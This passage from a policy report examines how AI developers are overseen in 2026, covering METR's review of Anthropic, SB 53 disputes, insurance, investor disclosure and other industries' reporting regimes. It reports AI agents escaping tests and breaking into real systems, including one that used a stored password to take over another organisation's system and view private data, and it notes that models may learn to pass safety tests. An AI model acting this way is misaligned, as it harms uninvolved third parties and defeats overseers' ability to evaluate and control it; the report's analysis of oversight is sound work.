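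Anthropic soon gave METR more freedom. From 15 October, six METR staff had company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. In November, after a review with extensive access to private data, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

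The public cannot check that judgement, so readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry, and METR had at least secured the right to reveal that redactions had occurred.

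Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It accepts free use of AI models from developers, though not cash, and some of its funding comes indirectly from a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to monitor a company with thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

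METR has repeatedly published criticism of a company whose goodwill it depends on, which partly answers the charge of bias. Its lack of authority, which Gyges ranks last, is harder to answer, because Anthropic can continue developing the model even if METR says publicly that the evidence is inadequate.

Outside review is also spreading beyond one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. A Claude model had carried out the January intrusion by then, but Anthropic did not discover it until August and so could not have told METR about it. A reviewer who depends on a developer's own knowledge can miss incidents that the developer has not found.

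*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check, and that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about loss of control. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human oversight, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but this does not show that the model is safe.

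### When the law makes a company keep its word

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that rule at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Under this framework, it assesses each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then gives the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines which safeguards apply. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

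OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit with regulation. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the July breach had made most urgent.

The outcome may depend on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. If it did, it may only have failed to publish them. If it didn't, it is hard to see how it followed its framework. OpenAI's records would show whether it did, and the state attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is better placed than a non-profit to demand them.

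The dispute shows one advantage of making a company's own rules legally binding. OpenAI had promised something specific, so an outsider could notice that it was missing. Under the White House accord, the Midas Project could have complained about the same omission but could not have alleged a breach of the law.

But the deterrent is weak. Three violations at the maximum fine would cost $3 million, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month, ten thousand times as much. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If a company commits only to "appropriate safeguards", it is hard to show that it broke its commitment.

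Developers have already begun to separate their ambitions from their legal obligations. OpenAI keeps one framework for its own use and another for regulators. Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first to create a weaker "compliance" framework alongside its main one, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei again defended the approach on grounds of flexibility. If the law made every published intention enforceable, some companies would publish fewer of them, so a legislature that wants a particular safeguard may have to require it explicitly.

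### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Gyges writes that societies mostly use self-regulation for entertainment, where age ratings for films and games avoid disputes over free speech. Makers of dangerous products have also tried it, and economists have studied the results more closely than anyone has studied self-regulation in AI.

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt the codes, but for more than a decade they did not need outside certification that they were following them.

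King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with what was normal for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want a good reputation without making the improvements.

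Because joining was voluntary, members might have improved slowly for reasons unconnected with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase equalled more than three years of progress.

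The same two economists found nearly the opposite effect on accidents. Their companion paper of the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Critics of self-regulation often cite only the pollution result, which makes the programme look like a complete failure.

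One possible explanation is that the harm falls on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while routine pollution reaches people who may never learn where it came from. If that is right, self-regulation among AI developers should work best against conspicuous failures that stop the company's own work, and worst against quiet intrusions into strangers' systems, like those the victims didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

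Researchers could compare members with non-members only because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined. AI has no equivalent data, so both supporters and critics of the White House accord will find it hard to prove their case.

### Why the nuclear operators did better

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the American nuclear industry into creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sent teams that included experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant for about two weeks at a time. It graded plants from one to five and told the chief executives at an annual meeting how their plants compared. The grades also affected what the utilities paid the industry's own insurer.

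The standard account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on interviews and documents and named for the idea that an accident at any plant could close them all. Performance improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The improvement cannot all be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same years. Every operator had also joined INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison.

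Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO told the utility's board bluntly that its managers had failed, and this pressure forced out both the president and the chairman within months.

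AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator in the country | Six signatories, with no Chinese developers |
| Shared fate | One accident could close every plant | A scandal at one hurts the others, but can also send it customers |
| Rivalry | Mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers | Intense competition |
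| Inspection | One common body that graded every plant | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Agreed measures of safety | Shutdowns, equipment failures, radiation doses | Few, and a model may learn to pass the tests |
| Penalty from peers | Disgrace before other chief executives; dearer insurance | Embarrassment |
| Regulator in reserve | Could close a plant | The EU can restrict sales; no US agency has comparable powers over frontier models |

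Rivalry may be the most serious difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers. A nuclear utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing by teaching one in California how to run a safer plant. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence because competitors might learn from it. A common inspectorate could perhaps get around this by keeping findings confidential, as INPO did, but its members would have to trust it with their most closely guarded secrets.

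The developers could change some of the other conditions themselves. For example, the signatories could pay for a single body to inspect them all by the same standard and share the rankings with all of them. The accord's regular meetings would be an obvious place to start.

### Self-regulation with a regulator watching

Short and Toffel (2010) tested the role of regulators directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed themselves to self-policing by using a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then improved their compliance.

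Plants were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, which suggests that some managers wanted to obey the law. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

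The evidence is observational, and regulators choose which plants to inspect, so differences between the plants may explain part of the pattern. The pattern still fits the history of the other two programmes. INPO inspected its members and had an active regulator behind it, while Responsible Care had no outside certification during the years when its members' pollution compared badly.

It also suggests that the lack of threats in the White House accord matters less than the lack of inspection. Trump did not force the companies to sign, and their leaders may well have meant what they promised. But no American official routinely visits frontier developers to check whether their test systems are properly isolated or whether anyone reads the alerts. Among the AI laws in force, only the EU's lets a regulator evaluate frontier models itself.

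## Do customers, investors and insurers make developers safer?

Frontier developers depend on outside money, so customers, investors and insurers can put pressure on them without waiting for a legislature. A large customer can cancel its contract, an investor can refuse to fund the next model, and an insurer can decline coverage. But developers seem to have lost little business so far over the incidents of 2026.

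### Customers kept buying

A business that pays for an AI model can respond to a failure by switching supplier, buying less or asking for better terms, such as prompt notice of incidents or an indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses). To do this, it needs to know that the failure happened, whether the same weakness affects the product it uses, and whether a competing product is any safer.

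Anthropic's sales are the best available evidence of how customers reacted to incidents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its models during that quarter. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributed this to unpopular models, a data retention problem and strong competition, and did not mention the intrusions. Anthropic also lost ground to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the summer's best-known break-in. If customers had been punishing developers for incidents, OpenAI should have lost business too.

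These figures don't rule out some customer pressure. Growth might have been faster without the incidents, and a total can hide individual cancellations. Still, even cautious buyers kept signing up. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Charles Schwab was an early partner in a Claude product for financial advisers that Anthropic launched in September. Invesco and several others joined in late October, the same week that Anthropic described the intrusions to investors. Anthropic recommends that these advisers use a plan with audit logs, which help them meet record-keeping duties, so regulating customers can create demand for some controls.

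Customers can push a developer towards fewer limits as well as more. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies, a very large customer of Anthropic, to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

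Contracts can also protect the buyer without protecting anyone else. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity gives a developer a reason to prevent failures that harm its customers, but it would not have compensated Hugging Face for the July breach.

### The restaurant grades

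Customers may respond more to safety information when it is simple. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C based on hygiene inspections. In areas that adopted the full rule, restaurants had to display the grade to diners. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

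Supporters of compulsory disclosure often cite this study, but its health result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Illness fell as the outbreak ended, and it fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

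Their criticism does not overturn the finding that diners noticed the grades, but the hospital figures were the best evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without those figures, the higher scores might partly reflect inspectors who were reluctant to give a B.

Customers would find incident reports harder to use than the hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows. County inspectors visited every restaurant and graded them all on one scale, whereas a developer may have published more incidents than its rivals because it looked harder for them. A customer who only counted incidents would rate Anthropic, which searched its records widely, below a company that never searched. Diners also protect themselves by avoiding a dirty kitchen, but AI incidents often harm people other than the customer.

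### How share prices react

Investors who think a failure will reduce a company's future profits can sell their shares, pay less for new ones or vote against the directors. Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share's price. These studies compare the share's return around the date of the news with the return economists would have expected from the whole market's movement. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its "abnormal return" is −2%.

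Many studies have measured how cybersecurity breaches affect companies' market value. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost about 2.1% of their value within two days of an announcement. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a drop of about 0.6% after companies exposed personal data. The drop grew slightly the next day, then shrank and lost statistical significance. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found a significant fall only when intruders reached confidential data.

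These averages may be too low because companies do not announce every attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. Companies may have hidden the more serious attacks, or investors may also have punished the concealment. The researchers favoured the first explanation, and estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought one about 40% likely.

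There is much less research on AI incidents. The most famous fall in share price came in February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake about a telescope in a promotional video. Alphabet lost almost 8% of its value, or about $100 billion, in a day. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors worried that Microsoft would overtake Google in search. Share prices can fall sharply after an AI failure that has little to do with safety.

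The summer of 2026 provided few good tests of how investors respond to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, while Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. By mid-November investors were selling AI shares generally. In *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, Barmann (2026) called it about the worst time for the industry in recent memory. The sell-off would make it hard to isolate the effect of one incident on share prices.

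### Why private companies escape some of the pressure

A private company has no daily share price that could fall, and it does not have to publish regular reports. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, blame a 2012 US law, the JOBS Act, for letting very large companies stay private. Before the act, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or income. Employees who received shares as pay do not count, and a fund that pools money from hundreds of people can count as one shareholder.

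Private investors still have influence. Someone about to invest $1 billion can ask questions that a small shareholder cannot, and can decline to invest if the answers are bad. But customers and the public usually do not hear those answers, and the investor may care no more than they do about harm to strangers. According to Barmann, OpenAI has delayed its own listing, probably until 2027, so it still relies on private investors.

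Anthropic is no longer a private company. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 and sold about 956 million new ones (Anthropic, 2026), raising roughly $79 billion before fees. If news of an incident had reduced the price by 2.1%, Anthropic would have raised about $1.7 billion less, which is more than 1,600 times California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident.

Pressure from investors weakens once the share sale is over. A falling share price then hurts shareholders and staff, but takes no money from the company until it wants to sell more shares. Anthropic may well have to sell more, given its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

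Outside shareholders also have few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust chooses most of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake, and Anthropic created the trust to balance profit against its public mission. This arrangement could keep impatient investors from blocking an expensive safety measure, but it could equally let managers resist investors who wanted better safety.

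### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important, even by accident. Anthropic described its risks in about 90 of its filing's 300 pages. It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already bypassed some of them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

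The filing contains more about incidents than a California report has to. As Almazora describes it, four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about consumer protection and safety. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft.

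In July, Anthropic had announced break-ins at three organisations, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic says it is investigating three real-world incidents*, and it had announced a fourth in September, although Almazora called the test failures "previously undisclosed". The filing therefore mainly brought already public incidents to investors' attention.

Investor disclosures can also cover only what a company knows. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June. At least two of the intrusions had happened by then, but Anthropic had not detected them, so it could not have disclosed them in the draft.

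Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic said much less about risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. Securities law does not require one, because companies must disclose only what is material to investors.

### An AI incident rule for listed companies

Strauss and colleagues want to use securities law to get more information about AI failures. They studied 7,856 AI-related filings that listed companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to announce important events. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety problems rarely appeared. A language model classified about two-thirds of the filings as positive in tone.

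Strauss and colleagues' main proposal copies the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents. A listed company would have to announce a material AI incident on the same type of form and to the same deadline. Each year, it would also describe how it tests and monitors its AI systems and who is responsible for them. To bring in private developers, they would make companies register with the SEC once they had raised about $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders, counting the people behind each investment fund individually.

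A company would report any event that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Examples include a model that sets the wrong price for loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to thresholds based on a model's abilities because courts and investors already understand it.

The same test would miss some dangerous events. If one of Anthropic's agents did $50 million of damage to a stranger's systems and Anthropic paid for all of it, the cost would be about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue. Lawyers could still argue that the event was material because it might lead to investigations or a ban. Courts weigh the size of a possible consequence as well as its probability. But if an agent escaped and did no damage, the event would be easier to dismiss, although it might be a better warning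 of a catastrophe. The rule would also require reports of some events that endanger nobody, such as a long outage at a profitable service.

An SEC item would therefore suit the purpose of informing investors, but a safety regulator would still need its own definition of an incident.

### Insurers need something to count

An insurer can charge a careless company more, require precautions before offering cover, or refuse to insure a risk. Tomei and colleagues give an example from commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. To do the same for AI, an insurer has to estimate how often failures will happen and how much they will cost.

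Some insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies. Insurers can decide whether to use these clauses, so their availability is not evidence of how many businesses have lost cover.

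Other insurers have begun to sell policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI tool works less well than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. These products mostly suit businesses that want to insure a particular AI tool, rather than developers whose models might cause a disaster.

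Developers' own insurance cover looks small compared with the possible harm. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of damage. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

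Insurers struggle with rare disasters because a short record without accidents is consistent with very different levels of risk. Suppose six developers have operated for four years without a $1 billion accident, which gives an insurer 24 developer-years of experience. Even if each developer had a 12% chance of such an accident every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). The average cost of covering one developer could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $120 million a year.

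Smaller failures happen more often, so insurers have more data on them. Suppose incident reports showed that one developer's agents escaped from tests three times a year, and experts thought that one escape in 200 would cause a $1 billion loss. The expected cost would be $15 million a year. If the developer reduced its escapes to one a year, the expected cost would fall to $5 million, and an insurer could pass the $10 million saving on to the developer. The one-in-200 figure would still be a guess, but each new report would help improve it.

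The states' anonymised annual summaries could help insurers estimate how often incidents happen across the industry, but not which developers should pay higher premiums. Insurers could require developers to share their own reports as a condition of cover, and legislators could make that easier by protecting those reports from use in other cases.

Insurers would face other problems even with better data. Tomei and colleagues point out that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across several industries at once. Covering many of those businesses would therefore not spread an insurer's risk very far. They also cite uncertainty about who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

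Insurers can reward good security with lower premiums, so some people regard cyber insurance as an encouraging precedent. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that, in the market's early years, some insurers lacked good data on losses and relied on competitors' prices or guesswork. A company can learn little about how safe it is from a premium set this way.

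### Character.AI and the cost of waiting

This kind of discipline can work slowly, as it did with Character.AI, whose chatbots played invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company and Google that October, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. Strauss and colleagues note that a court let the case proceed in May 2025, including claims of wrongful death and negligence. Other families also sued.

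Character.AI added some protections for teenagers in late 2024, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), more than two and a half years after Setzer's death.

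Lawsuits probably did more than customers to change the product. Many teenagers wanted to keep using it, and parents who would have objected often did not know what their children were doing. The company restricted under-18s after lawsuits, press coverage and pressure from legislators, and lost some of its most committed users as a result. Investors had valued the business at more than $1 billion, so the danger to users had not deterred them.

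The bankruptcy is weaker evidence of either kind of discipline because it could have had several causes. The lawsuits were expensive, Google had hired the founders in 2024, and competition from general-purpose chatbots was growing.

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of $1 billion. People with unpaid claims would have to share the proceeds with other creditors. The service will keep running under its new owner, without the accounts of under-18s. The collapse may frighten other companies' investors into asking more questions, but it came too late for people already harmed and may leave little money to compensate them.

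### The case for using markets

Tomei and colleagues nevertheless argue that governments should make more use of insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks on companies. Businesses already treat AI risk as a financial risk, and uncertainty about it discourages many from adopting the technology. A developer that can prove its product is safer should therefore be able to sell more. A company that fails an important audit can also lose a contract without any action by a regulator.

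They describe an investor's view of an AI project with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*) is the expected profit, *σ*(*X*) measures how much the result could vary, and *λ* is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a careful project has an expected profit of $90 million and a variability of $50 million, while a hasty one has an expected profit of $100 million and a variability of $150 million. If *λ* is 0.5, the careful project is worth $65 million to the investor and the hasty one $25 million. If enthusiasm for AI reduces *λ* to 0.05, the values become $87.5 million and $92.5 million, and the investor prefers the hasty project.

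A company's expected profit leaves out harm to strangers unless somebody can make the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. They want standardised disclosures about how companies develop and use AI, so that insurers, auditors and investors can compare them. Developers have reasons to withhold the most useful information, including details of their incidents. A government that wanted to rely more on markets would probably have to require developers to publish this information, or at least give insurers access to it.

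## What has mandatory reporting achieved in other industries?

For decades, governments have required companies in other industries to disclose their failures, and economists have measured some of the results. Under a reporting law, companies may file more reports, someone may learn something useful from them, and fewer people may get hurt. People often confuse these three effects, though each can happen without the next.

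The number of reports is a poor guide to harm. Known data breaches in the US multiplied in the 2000s as states began to require companies to disclose them, at least partly because the statistics now included breaches that companies would once have kept quiet. A study of whether such a law works has to measure the harm itself, such as thefts or injuries.

### Data breaches and identity theft

California's data breach notification law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had such a law by the end of 2009. These laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who learn that a company has lost their data can cancel their cards or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to notify people.

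Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, gives a simple example. Between 2006 and 2007, complaints per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado, which had adopted a law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. If complaints in Colorado would otherwise have risen by the same amount as in New Mexico, the law prevented 8 complaints per 100,000 people.

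Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% across all the states. The estimate is imprecise, and the working-paper version put the reduction at 5.7%, with a plausible range from 1.7% to 9.8%. It may also be too high. Their data covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets, while company breaches caused at most about 35% of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only that 35%, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about 17% to reduce the total by 6%. That would be surprising, because few people acted on the warnings. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it.

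*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in the misuse of data over the longer term. Breach counts are hard to interpret because the laws lead firms to disclose more breaches, but Kesari notes that the study also found no effect on identity theft complaints.

Kesari's own study looked at what each state's law required. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose complaints had previously followed the same path. The basic duty to tell customers reduced complaints by about 5.6%. The reduction was about 9.6% for a duty to notify a state regulator as well, 9.3% for a fixed deadline and 3.4% for a right to sue. Complaints rose by about 4.9% where the law made companies disclose even breaches they judged harmless. Kesari suggests that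 an exemption for harmless breaches may help because a company usually has to investigate before it can claim one.

These figures are more useful as a rough ranking than as precise estimates. Kesari had only about 20 years of data, victims report only a fraction of identity theft, and the comparison states were a poor match for some provisions. He also could not determine why notifying a regulator helped.

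Customers' anger is probably not the main reason. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores. It compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away, because customers could switch most easily where a rival was close. It found no sign that stores near a rival lost business after the news broke. The data came from debit cards at a single bank, and the estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15%. The number of visits varies less, and the estimate for visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%.

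If breach laws do reduce identity theft, they may therefore work mainly by warning people who can protect themselves. A warning could also help when an AI agent steals a stranger's password, because the victim could then change it.

### Mine safety records

The best evidence that disclosure can prevent injuries comes from American mines. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank financial reform law that required SEC-registered companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These companies also had to announce any "imminent danger order" from an inspector within four business days.

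The federal mine safety agency had been posting records of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, so the new law changed only how many people were likely to see them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, which had the same safety rules but no new duty to disclose.

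The working-paper version covers more than 26,000 mines from 2002 to 2013. Christensen and colleagues found that safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the mines covered by the new law, relative to the others. Injuries that were fatal, caused permanent disability or kept a miner off work for at least a week fell by 13%. Coal mines covered by the law also produced about 7% less per hour of labour, a cost the researchers valued at 0.9% of revenue.

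The main weakness is that Congress passed the law after a disaster, and listed companies may have reacted more strongly than private ones to the disaster itself. To check this, the researchers looked at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to it in much the same way. Inspectors might also have become reluctant to issue citations that investors would see, but minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell too.

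Investors seem part of the explanation. Share prices fell an average of 0.4% in the two days after a company announced an imminent danger order, and 0.8% if the order concerned a coal mine. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in a company's filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website. Top executives also had to certify the reports, which may have drawn their attention to safety.

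### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity about one company can also make others safer. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers it had fined more than a set amount, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. If workplaces near the two employers then behaved differently, the press release was probably the reason.

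*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study, reports that after a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Johnson also found fewer injuries, and improvements up to 50 kilometres away. He estimated that one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections.

The study measures the effect of publicity for employers with fines near the threshold, so its results may not apply to employers with much smaller or larger fines. Employers improved only where unions were strong, probably because unions could use the bad publicity to demand changes.

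Government inspectors had found the violations in both the mines and the workplaces. These studies are good evidence for publicising what inspectors find, but they do not test whether companies will report failures that only they know about.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. It requires industrial plants to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their own figures for their yearly releases of listed chemicals, and the agency publishes them. Romanosky and colleagues summarise two studies of how investors reacted. James Hamilton found that the first publication of the data reduced the share prices of the companies concerned by about 0.3%, an average loss of $4.1 million. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell the most later reduced their emissions the most.

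Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half in about a decade. Supporters of disclosure often credit the inventory, but researchers cannot easily separate its effect from that of new pollution rules and cleaner technology, because the law covered large plants across the country at once and there were no comparable figures from before it.

Some of the reported fall may also not have been real. Plants estimate many of their releases instead of measuring them, and can report lower figures by changing how they estimate. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported numbers also followed an unusual pattern, which can be a sign of guesswork or invention. The studies of Responsible Care's effect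 on pollution used the same inventory, so their results depend on members and non-members having reported with similar accuracy.

### How aviation divides the work

In American aviation, different organisations report, investigate and regulate. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident or certain serious incidents. The board investigates and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can do both, decides whether to act on the recommendations.

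The National Transportation Safety Board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine American industries, explains that access to information about the accident gives companies a reason to cooperate. The board's political independence and lack of regulatory power also encourage cooperation.

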